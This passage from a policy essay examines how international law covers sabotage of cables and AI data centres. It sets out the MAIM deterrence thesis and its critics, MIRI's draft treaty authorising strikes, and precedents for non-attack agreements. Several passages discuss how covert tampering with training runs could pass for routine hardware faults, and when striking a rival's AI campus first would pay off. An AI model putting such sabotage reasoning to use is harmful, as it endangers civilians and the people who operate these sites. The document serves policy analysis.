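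Governments have defended the rule on political motives. When Belgium joined the convention in 2005, it reserved a right to refuse extradition for political offences in exceptional circumstances. Canada, Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States objected, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the suppression of terrorist bombings*. Belgium withdrew the reservation in 2008. The database lists the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as parties, but not Iran.

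The duty has limits even among parties. State C's prosecutors must treat the case like any other grave crime, so they can still drop it. A party may also opt out of binding settlement of disputes about the convention, as China and Bahrain have done.

The offence also depends on the weapon. It covers incendiary devices and drones that carry explosives, but not malicious code, a severed power line or, probably, rifle shots at a transformer. The International Law Association notes the same limit for cables, which the convention may protect from explosives but not from anchors. The main treaty on hacking is the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has a similar but narrower rule, and neither Russia nor China has joined it.

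Article 19 contains the largest exclusion. The convention does not govern what armed forces do in an armed conflict, because the law of armed conflict does, so it does not cover Iran's March strikes on the Emirates and Bahrain. The exclusion also applies in peacetime to a state's military forces when they carry out official duties that other international rules govern. This goes further than Article XV of the 1884 convention, which exempted only belligerents.

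Klein's *International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings*, a 2009 introductory note for the UN, reports that some states feared this exclusion would legitimise "state terrorism". Some made declarations limiting it to forces that respect international law, while others read "armed forces" broadly enough to include police. Similar clauses later became one of the main obstacles to a general treaty against terrorism. The preamble says that the exclusion does not make unlawful acts lawful, but Klein thinks the exclusion makes prosecution less certain.

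The convention still covers criminals whom a government hires in secret. It counts civilians as part of a state's military forces only if they support those forces and are under the forces' formal command, control and responsibility. A government that denies sending a bomber can hardly claim that the bomber was under its formal command. But if the bomber gets home, that same government's prosecutors decide whether to bring the case.

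### When a government orders the sabotage

Besides the ban on force and the right of self-defence against an armed attack, two other rules of international law bear on peacetime sabotage by a state. A state must respect other states' sovereignty, so it may not send agents to damage property on their territory. It also must not intervene by coercing another government over matters that government is free to decide, such as industrial policy.

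Suppose that a rival government secretly orders each of the following acts against a company that is training an AI model, and that nobody is hurt:

| | A ship's anchor severs a cable 50 nautical miles offshore | An intruder corrupts the training run but damages no hardware | A bomb destroys the site's power substation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which state is the victim?** | Disputed | The host state | The host state |
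| **Breach of territorial sovereignty?** | No, though it breaches the customary ban on damaging cables | Disputed | Yes |
| **Use of force?** | Uncertain, because the main effect is lost service | Probably not | Yes, on most views |
| **Armed attack?** | Probably not for a single cable | Probably not | Probably not, but a series of bombings might be |

Any of the three could also be unlawful intervention if the aim was to coerce the host government, for example to make it abandon an AI programme. If the rival only wanted to slow a competitor down, coercion would be harder to prove.

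The difficulty of identifying which state is the victim of an attack is peculiar to cables. In *Security of Submarine Cables and Pipelines under Public International Law*, Azaria (2025) argues that no state is the victim of an armed attack on a commercial cable beyond the territorial sea. The cable has no flag, the coastal state generally has no jurisdiction over it, and no state practice supports a claim by the owner's home state. After explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Danish and Swedish EEZs in 2022, officials from both countries said they did not regard the blasts as attacks on their countries. The International Law Association's cable committee, which Azaria chairs, was more open to such claims in its 2024 report, and found that a country connected to a cable has a close enough link to count as the target.

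Bombing a substation on land raises no such question. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that American involvement in blowing up underwater pipelines and attacking oil installations was an unlawful use of force and violated Nicaragua's sovereignty. A substation is closely comparable to those targets.

The gap between a use of force and an armed attack, however, is the same on land as at sea. Courts look at the scale and effects of an attack but have never set a precise threshold. They have left open whether several small attacks could together amount to an armed attack. The International Law Association notes that the United States does not accept the gap and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. The United States might therefore regard a strike in response to the substation bombing as lawful, while most other governments would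 call it a new act of aggression.

Cyber intrusion is the least settled of the three. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law has no specific rule on sovereignty that prohibits cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention, but other governments disagree. The rules on the use of force also mainly concern physical harm. An intruder who wipes months of training may cost the developer more than a burnt-out transformer would, without breaking any hardware. Azaria says that economic damage or lost data is not an established test of an armed attack, although a few states have suggested that severe economic damage from a cyber operation could be enough. The International Law Association's committee on the use of force has warned that counting economic harm could expand self-defence unacceptably. That is a good reason to keep the threshold high, but a high threshold means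 the cheapest way to sabotage an AI developer has the weakest legal response.

If an act against a data centre is unlawful but not an armed attack, the host state has much the same options as a state that has lost a cable, and it too must first show which government was responsible.

### The UN's voluntary norms

UN members have also agreed on voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, three of which concern critical infrastructure. Broadly, a state should not carry out or support cyber operations that intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. It should also protect its own and help other states whose infrastructure is under attack when they ask. Kavanagh reports that members agreed in 2021 that critical infrastructure can include whatever is essential to the general integrity or availability of the internet, and takes this to include cables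 and their equipment on land.

Major cloud sites might qualify on the same basis, but the internet would work without any particular AI training site. Such a site would have to rely on its government declaring it critical, since each state decides for itself what counts. RUSI says that rules in the EU, Britain and the United States already treat data centres as critical or essential infrastructure. A rival is free to regard such a designation as merely a useful label for a strategic asset.

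The norm against damaging infrastructure adds little to existing law because it is limited to acts that already breach international law. It also concerns only cyber operations, so it would not cover damage from an anchor or a bomb. IISD, a Canadian think tank, reports that the UN working group's final report of July 2025 again described the norms as voluntary and non-binding. Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that states disagree about whether to write more norms or first apply the ones they have, and that they did not adopt a proposed checklist for applying them. A draft of the final report did list undersea cables and cloud services together as threatened infrastructure, according to CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report*.

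Defence ministries have a newer and more practical set of principles for the seabed. The *Guiding Principles for Underwater Infrastructure Defence Exchanges (GUIDE)*, from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, state that they create no new legal obligations. Seventeen countries adopted them in May 2026, including Singapore, France, Britain and Qatar, but not the United States, China or Russia. The principles recommend considering the connected elements that cables need to function, which could include a data centre where a cable ends, but not the thousands of others inland.

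### What hides sabotage of a data centre

A ship's crew can plausibly call a broken cable an accident, because most breaks are accidents.

Nobody needs such an excuse for a missile or an explosive drone. The harder question after a strike may be what the attacker was aiming at. RUSI thinks Iran very probably meant to hit the AWS sites in the Emirates, but the damage in Bahrain may have been incidental. Cables can also be damaged incidentally, as probably happened in the Red Sea in 2024. *Untwisting the Security of Undersea Internet Cables* (Opderbeck, 2026) describes how a Houthi missile disabled a ship, whose dragging anchor then damaged cables.

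Routine failures can hide subtle sabotage of an AI site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, and traced most of them to faulty hardware. A saboteur who caused a few more, or who made some chips return slightly wrong results, might go unnoticed. Fires in power transformers and leaks in cooling systems also have ordinary causes. Cable operators know when a cable breaks, but an AI developer may learn only weeks later that a model is worse than it should be, and may attribute the problem to its own engineers' mistakes.

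Once the developer suspects sabotage, it can investigate more easily than a cable owner because the machines, logs and staff are in one place, under the authority of the host's police. But only the operator and the host government can examine them, so a rival could dismiss their findings. After a cable break, other governments and private companies can check ship-tracking data and sometimes marks on the seabed for themselves. The operator may also keep quiet, since disclosing tampering could alarm customers and reveal how its systems work.

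Proving who ordered an attack is as hard for data centres as it is for cables. A hacker can route an attack through computers in several countries, much as a shipowner can hide behind a foreign flag and a shell company. The same legal standard applies to both, and the International Law Association notes that it is demanding. The International Court of Justice has held that giving a group weapons or logistical support does not by itself make the group's attack an armed attack by the supporting state. Some scholars think this standard is poorly suited to attacks by loosely controlled proxies, but nobody has yet established an easier test.

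### Who loses, and for how long

Sharing cables discourages states from cutting them. In September 2025, one anchor-dragging incident damaged four major cable systems in the Red Sea, with effects in the Middle East, Asia and Europe. An attacker that cuts cables in such a place harms neutral countries and perhaps its own trade.

Ordinary cloud data centres have some of this protection, as Yandex's foreign users showed. An AI training cluster has much less. It may have one owner and produce one model, and a government that fears the model could see destroying the cluster as a clear gain. A treaty can define the offence more precisely or widen jurisdiction, but it cannot give the attacker a stake in the site's survival. The incentive to attack is weaker in some cases, because many AI sites also serve foreign customers, and their owners can host more services for other countries in the same buildings.

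Repair times differ just as much. A broken cable is usually back in service within weeks, unless the repair ship is slow to start. According to SMEX, Amazon expected full restoration of its services in the Gulf to take months. Large power transformers take even longer to replace. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put their average American lead time at 128 weeks, about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. The wait for AI chips varies more, because it depends on the buyer's share of what a few manufacturers can produce, and its competitors want the same chips.

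| What the attacker destroys | Typical time to restore or replace |
|---|---|
| Submarine cable | One to three weeks of work, often after a wait of weeks for a ship |
| Cloud data centre | Months, on Amazon's estimate for the Gulf |
| Large power transformer | About two and a half years for a new order in mid-2025 |
| Complete AI campus | One to two years to build, if chips and power equipment are available |

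Replacement times sometimes overstate the loss. A grid company may have a spare transformer, and a developer may have spare chips elsewhere. Cloud services can move to other sites, though a training run that needed the whole cluster cannot easily do so. A single campus is also easier to guard than thousands of kilometres of cable, but enough drones could overwhelm its defences.

The substation may therefore be a saboteur's best target. It is often outside the buildings that house the chips, and a small bomb there could stop the work for longer than a broken cable would. Compensation would not undo the damage if a rival had meanwhile taken the lead. Cable law can rely on courts that take years because the cable is back in service long before the judgment.

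### Which gaps matter for data centres

| Weakness in cable law | How it applies to data centres | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The injured state cannot arrest the crew at sea | The host has full powers on its own land; the problem returns for ships on the high seas and for satellites | Absent on land |
| No state is clearly the victim | The host state is | Absent on land |
| States need not prosecute suspects | The 1997 convention requires it for bombings, but not for hacking or for acts of armed forces | Smaller for bombings |
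| Most sabotage falls short of an armed attack | The same thresholds apply | Shared |
| Innocent causes hide sabotage | Airstrikes are obvious, but tampering can pass for a routine fault | Shared, and worse for tampering |
| Protection falls away in war | A data centre that contributes to military action can become a lawful target | Shared |
| Restraint depends on the attacker losing too | A rival may gain from destroying an AI cluster | Worse |
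| Courts work slowly | Replacement can take years, and a lost lead may be permanent | Worse |

The gaps that disappear on land mostly concern boarding ships and trying suspects, the problems that have occupied Finnish courts and scholars of piracy. A treaty that copied the cable rules and corrected these faults would therefore do little for data centres, except the few at sea or in orbit. Extending the duty to extradite or prosecute to cyber sabotage and attacks without explosives would help more, because rival governments have already accepted the 1997 convention, which could serve as a model. That would still not cover attacks by armed forces, which caused most of the known damage to data centres in 2026.

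## Should states promise not to attack AI compute?

Only governments can restrain their own armed forces. One way is a non-attack agreement, in which states promise not to attack a defined class of installations, as India and Pakistan did for their nuclear sites in 1988. Some strategists oppose such a promise for AI compute because they think that if rival governments can wreck each other's most advanced AI projects, the threat could stop any one country from dominating the rest. The dispute is mostly about a few very large sites where a developer might create artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every cognitive task.

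### The case for keeping the threat

The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) thesis comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect devastating retaliation.

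The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of ASI could invent weapons fast enough to overpower every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear arms. Its rivals could not trust a promise that it would hold back, but they could detect the project early and damage it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that the most advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most labs also guard their secrets poorly. Sabotage would be dangerous, but less so than living under a state with sole control of ASI. If every government reasons this way, each expects its rivals to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, so none attempts one.

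Under MAIM, a government would sabotage a rival's project before the rival could use the result, whereas a nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat does not depend on identifying the saboteur, because a developer who expects to lose a training run has less reason to start it.

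The sabotage would escalate in steps, from covert operations that degrade training runs to overt cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that the lower steps give the rival a chance to back down and show the attacker whether it needs to go further. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and make their data centres more transparent. They also advise building AI sites far from cities, so that a physical strike would kill fewer people.

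Some people already recommend attacks on AI compute. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy Proposal", 2026), a German news report, says an American expert advised bombing Chinese data centres to prevent a breakthrough to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Present law gives these positions little support, since training a model is not an armed attack.

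### Where critics expect the threat to fail

The threat of sabotage works only if governments can judge each other's progress. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage the project unnecessarily. Or it might miss a better algorithm, which would not appear in satellite images. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Closer spying would help, but a government cannot easily tell a spy who is checking its progress from one who is stealing its methods.

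Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, not from MAIM, and that inspections would reduce them. The first point is fair, because governments would fear each other's projects even if nobody had written about deterrence. The second is circular, as MIRI points out in its essay. A government would need to threaten sabotage to get inspections, but it would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

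It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", when a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. They expect this to take months or years, which would leave time to intervene. In its essay, MIRI considers this line far too late and doubts that outsiders could see when a developer crossed it, since AI takes over research gradually. It would rather limit chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres, which are easier to monitor.

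Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line does not need to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that line is. But a company that trains a slightly larger model may not know that it is near anyone's red line, whereas a state that attacks a power grid knows it is attacking.

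Even a well-timed attack might only delay the project. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to rebuild, move training elsewhere, spread it over several sites or go underground. According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises its author had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

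Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might continue. They argue that it would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, leaving less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. A delay could matter, given how long an AI campus takes to replace. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be far less stable.

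The critics worry most about escalation. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, and its threat of sabotage would then not be credible. If both sides took the threats seriously, Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think escalating in small steps would prevent this, because early, limited sabotage would show that a government was serious before anyone launched a missile.

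Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives rough probabilities for a scenario in which the United States leads. He puts the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had ASI at 70 per cent. If China did expect that, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance of the outcome MAIM's supporters want, and a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. They are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that anyone who relies on the threat should also plan for the second outcome.

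### Treaties that would permit strikes

Other proposals would put the threat into a treaty. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in *TIME* for a moratorium on advanced AI and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's researchers have since drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which the United States and China would sign first.

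According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, less than a tenth of what each of about 30 models had already used by 2025. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility.

Article XII authorises "Protective Actions" against anyone who breaks these limits in order to build ASI. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force. The attacking state needs "credible evidence" and must act proportionately. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to seize territory or force regime change. The other parties promise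 not to retaliate.

The draft makes these attacks easier to start than its list of conditions suggests. It covers states that never signed, but a treaty between other countries cannot remove their protection under the UN Charter, which overrides conflicting agreements. The draft justifies the attacks as self-defence, a right it extends to attacks made before ASI exists. A council reviews each action afterwards, but its only initial members are the United States and China and its decisions must be unanimous, so either could block a finding against itself.

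MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* includes an alternative, a council of 15 states that decides by majority. However, the draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so an attacker would not have to prove the developer's intentions.

Both drafts require the attacker to minimise civilian harm only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict is stricter because it has no exception for mission requirements. A treaty clause also cannot turn a civilian data centre into a military objective.

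The drafters' precedents are Stuxnet, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These attacks show that governments use force against programmes they fear, but none relied on a treaty clause like Article XII. The drafters also cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which leaves the decision to the Security Council, whereas Article XII lets a single state act on its own judgement.

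MIRI defends allowing attacks by arguing that governments would attack anyway if they understood the danger, so a treaty should set conditions for doing so. Some of the procedures MIRI proposes could prevent mistaken attacks. A government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and must open a suspected site within 24 hours if the council orders an inspection. Those rules would be useful even in a treaty that authorised no force.

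### The case for restraint

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so there would be no single moment when one country had to strike or lose everything. He also wants better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and above all a society and an AI industry that can withstand attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict through resilience.

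The most concrete argument for restraint is that civilians depend on AI compute. A promise not to attack it would protect people like those who lost Yandex's services, whether or not anyone is racing towards superintelligence.

Mazarr also argues that the threat of sabotage could speed up a race. A country that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes could prevent the strike, so each side has a reason to hurry. Stopping voluntarily would also leave a country about as badly off as losing the project to an attack, which gives its government little reason to stop. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that mutual deterrence would instead slow both sides. Neither claim has been tested, because the known attacks on data centres in 2026 happened in wars and had other motives.

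The weakness of Mazarr's proposal is that it depends on a gradual transition. If one country suddenly pulled ahead, its rival would be most tempted to break the promise when it mattered most. Mazarr admits that fear could lead a country to do this even if the danger were imaginary, and that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. Dispersing and hiding data centres, which he recommends for resilience, would also make it harder for a rival to check how they were being used.

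The leading country could reassure other states about how it will use its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could do this, including by writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications for its AI models. A rival would have to trust that nobody would rewrite those specifications later.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends an intermediate option, a declared American strategy that sets specific penalties, such as sanctions, for attacks on AI infrastructure. This would help deter attacks on American data centres without the United States promising anything about other countries' sites.

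### When does it pay to strike first?

This example uses invented numbers. State A is deciding whether to attack state B's main AI campus, and A would lose 100 points if B gained a decisive lead in AI.

- If neither state attacks, A sees a 30 per cent chance that B gains the lead, which is an expected loss of 30 points.
- If A attacks, the chance falls to 10 per cent, but retaliation and other consequences cost A 40 points. The total is 50.
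- If B attacks A's data centres first, the damage costs A 30 points and the chance of B gaining the lead rises to 50 per cent. The total is 80.

If A is sure that B will not attack, it should wait, because waiting loses it 30 points and striking loses it 50. In a crisis it cannot be sure. If A sees a 50 per cent chance that B will attack first, its expected loss from waiting is half of 80 plus half of 30, or 55 points, so striking is the better choice. This is true whenever A puts the chance above 40 per cent. A rumour can push A past that point even if B's AI project has not changed. B is doing a similar calculation about A, so each side's preparations increase the other's fear. Arnold calls this a "preemptive spiral".

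Now suppose both states have promised not to attack, and A would lose 10 points through lost trust if it broke the promise. A would then lose 60 points by striking.

| Situation | A's loss if it waits | A's loss if it strikes | Better choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis, B certain not to attack | 30 | 50 | Wait |
| Crisis, 50% chance that B attacks first | 55 | 50 | Strike |
| Promise that A believes (chance falls to 10%) | 35 | 60 | Wait |
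| Promise that A does not believe (chance stays at 50%) | 55 | 60 | Wait, narrowly |
| Promise that A believes, but B races faster because it feels safe | 65 | 60 | Strike |

If A believes the promise, it works by removing A's fear of a first strike. If A does not believe it, the promise helps only through what A would lose by breaking it, and A would strike anyway if that loss were less than 5 points. The last row shows the situation that MAIM's supporters fear. It assumes that B's chance of gaining the lead rises to 60 per cent, or 80 per cent if B also attacks A's data centres, and that A's strike would still cut it to 10 per cent.

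Resilience could remove the incentive to strike first even if the states didn't trust each other. If A could recover from an attack well enough to reduce its loss from 80 points to 50, it would never gain by striking first, however much it feared an attack. Following the advice to build AI sites far from cities could make a first strike more attractive. If B's campus were so isolated that A would lose only 30 points by attacking it, instead of 40, A would gain by striking first once it saw more than a 20 per cent chance of being attacked, rather than 40 per cent. MAIM's supporters could reply that B would be less likely to race if its campus were so easy to hit.

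Nuclear deterrence is more stable because retaliation is almost certain. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where I is what the attacker loses by striking, D is what it also loses if the strike fails, and π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can reply. If I is 10 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than about 22 when π is 90 per cent, but more than 1,000 when π is 10 per cent. The paper finds no similar restraint in the race to AI that matches human abilities, because it assumes that the winner would leave its rival unable to strike back.

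That assumption applies to the end of the race. A country that has just lost a data centre still has its missiles, so for now any attacker has good reason to fear retaliation. The danger is that a government comes to believe it must act before this deterrent disappears.

### What the states of 1884 gave up, and what they kept

The 1884 cable convention left governments free to cut cables in wartime. MAIM's supporters want a broader freedom, since the sabotage they describe would happen in peacetime.

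The 1884 convention protected cables in peacetime but left states at war free to cut them. This exemption probably did little to endanger peace, because states gained little by cutting cables early. In 1914, Britain could wait until it had declared war to cut Germany's cables in the Channel, since they were no harder to cut then. A rival may not have that much time to stop an AI project that is about to succeed. A treaty that protected compute only in peacetime might therefore tempt a frightened government to start a war sooner.

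The strongest states also have different interests in protecting compute than they had in protecting cables. Britain, the leading cable and naval power, gained from remaining free to attack cables. A country that leads in AI has the most compute to lose and should welcome a promise of restraint. A country that is far behind may see sabotage as its only leverage. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete. Such a country is unlikely to give up sabotage unless it gets something in return, such as limits on the leader's training runs or a share in the benefits.

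### Could a narrower promise satisfy both camps?

Both camps want to spare many of the same targets. Arnold writes that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to avoid attacks on data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". They would therefore give up little by promising to spare ordinary cloud hosting, and the promise would protect most of the civilians whom the advocates of restraint worry about.

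Inference sites, which run trained models for users, are harder to deal with. If governments promised to protect all of them and excluded only training sites, the promise could protect the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to stop. Their proposed red line is a fleet of AI researchers at work, which is a trained model running in many copies.

A better promise would depend on what a rival can check. Governments could agree not to attack AI sites that their owners declare, open to inspection and keep within agreed limits, whether those sites train models or run them. In the example, the promise would reduce A's fear of a first strike, and the inspections and limits would keep B's chance of a decisive lead from rising. The promise would also give owners a reason to accept inspection without relying on the threat of sabotage, which makes MAIM's route to transparency circular.

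The agreement could omit any mention of sites outside the promise. MIRI's draft authorises force against violators, but a narrower text would not have to. The UN Charter's ban on force would still protect undeclared sites. Advocates of restraint would not have to sign a text that permits bombing, and MAIM's supporters would keep the ambiguity they consider useful for deterrence.

Some on both sides would still refuse. Mazarr might object that the agreement leaves out the hidden sites that governments fear most. MIRI would want much lower limits than any government now accepts, and might think that a promise protecting large training runs would protect the very thing it considers dangerous. The compromise is most likely to appeal to people who think inspectors could detect a dangerous project months before it succeeded. If inspectors could give only days of warning, neither the inspections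 nor the promise would reassure a frightened government for long.

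## What could an agreement to protect AI compute contain?

An agreement to spare declared AI sites would need written terms. Governments have already written agreements that protect nuclear sites, dams and monuments from attack, and all of them have since been tested in war.

### India and Pakistan's nuclear sites

On 31 December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), has three short articles. Each state must refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly," any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other country. The definition of an installation covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants and any store of significant radioactive material, and it does not distinguish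 civilian from military sites. Each government must give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January.

India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites grew out of fear of such attacks. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Pakistan then received reports that India might do the same to its enrichment plants. According to *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024), Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would respond by striking nuclear sites in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders publicly promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's sites, and officials needed three rounds of talks to turn the promise into a text. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts but gave it up because India feared it would lead to inspections,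 so the agreement has no inspectors and no body to hear complaints.

The lists give limited information about the sites. Only those from 1999 are public, and they give coordinates in degrees and minutes but not seconds, which Mehmood estimates locates a site only to within 3 to 6 km. He also reads the agreement as letting each government choose which sites to list, though the wording does not obviously support that. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* reports that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete, but neither government has made a public accusation.

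India and Pakistan have never missed a yearly exchange of their lists of nuclear installations. *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms that the two governments swapped lists on 1 January 2026, and News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that this was the 35th exchange in a row. It took place less than eight months after the two countries bombed each other, and after India had suspended the 1960 treaty on sharing the Indus rivers.

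No one has confirmed a deliberate attack on a listed site, including during the Kargil war of 1999 and the air clashes of 2019. The governments could also cite the agreement in a crisis. In May 1998, shortly before its own nuclear tests, Pakistan told India's envoy that it feared a strike on its nuclear sites, and India replied that it would uphold the agreement.

The fighting of May 2025 was a harder test. NTI's *Risky Business* (2025) concluded soon afterwards that no nuclear facility had been harmed. But in August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's former defence chief, gave a different account, according to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026). He said India had sent Harops, drones that circle until they find a target, to destroy radars near the city of Sargodha. One found no target, ran low on fuel and came down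 on the Kirana Hills, an area that many people link to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Independent reported that the UN's nuclear agency had found no radiation leak in Pakistan.

By Chauhan's account, India did not break the agreement, which forbids only actions "aimed at" causing damage. But IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026) quotes a former Indian diplomat who thinks Pakistan might have seen the drone's path as a deliberate plan to attack the hills. The agreement did not require India to explain the incident, and the public explanation took fifteen months.

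It is hard to tell how much of the restraint the agreement produced. The analyst Toby Dalton, whose view Mehmood disputes, credits deterrence instead, and neither country had attacked the other's sites before 1988. NTI attributes the agreement's survival to fear that fallout could drift over the attacker's own territory, but nobody has a comparable reason to fear a destroyed data centre.

### Dams, power stations and monuments

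Article 56 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, "even where these objects are military objectives", if the attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A power station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. In practice, the attacker is the first to judge whether these conditions are met. Article 56 does not cover research reactors or enrichment plants.

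Russia and Ukraine are both parties, yet Russian forces attacked the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in early 2022 and still hold it. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) calls this the first direct military attack on a working nuclear power plant. In June 2023 the Kakhovka dam, also under Russian control, collapsed after an explosion and flooded towns downstream. Akhtar and Neog contrast Article 56 with the India–Pakistan promise, which has no exceptions.

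Article 56 would not help a data centre, because an attack on one, like an attack on a cable, releases nothing dangerous.

The law on cultural property offers a closer model of how a site might qualify for protection. The 1954 Hague Convention created an international register for the most important monuments, but a monument could qualify only if it stood far enough from industrial centres and military targets. Most great monuments stand in cities, and governments registered only Vatican City and a few storage refuges. A 1999 protocol dropped the distance rule. Instead, the state that controls a site must declare that it will never use the site for military purposes or to shield military sites, and a committee of states decides whether to list it. An enemy may attack a listed site only if military use has made the site a military objective and an attack is the only feasible way to end that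 use. Senior commanders must give the order and, unless immediate self-defence prevents it, first warn the other side and allow it time to end the military use.

The committee can act quickly. In November 2024, during Israel's bombing of Lebanon, it gave provisional protection to 34 Lebanese sites in a single meeting. But Israel had not joined the protocol, and neither had Russia, whose strikes on Kyiv in June 2025 damaged the cathedral of Saint Sophia, a listed site.

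### Sites, offences and trials

An agreement on AI compute could borrow from all three regimes. The articles below are one possible wording.

> Article 1. This agreement protects data centres that serve the public. It also protects AI sites that a party has declared, opened to inspection and kept within the agreed limits. Protection extends to the power, cooling and network equipment on which these sites depend.

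The 1884 cable convention protected every lawfully laid cable that landed in a party's territory, without registration. That approach suits ordinary data centres, which are too numerous to list. But the convention did not apply on land, so it left out the landing stations. An AI agreement may need to cover supporting facilities on land, because a saboteur's easiest target at an AI campus may be its substation. If states also declared their AI sites, the list could be short. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* raises the possibility that much economic activity will come to depend on a few dozen very large campuses.

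The weaker side may refuse such a wide promise. India proposed in 1994 and again in 1998 to extend the 1988 agreement to cities and economic targets, and Pakistan declined both times. Pakistan's conventional forces were much weaker than India's, and the threat to Indian cities helped make up for that. In 1994 it asked India to pull back troops, aircraft and long-range artillery in return, which India would not do. A country that is behind in AI could likewise want to keep its threat to a rival's data centres, and ask for limits on the rival's training runs in return for giving it up.

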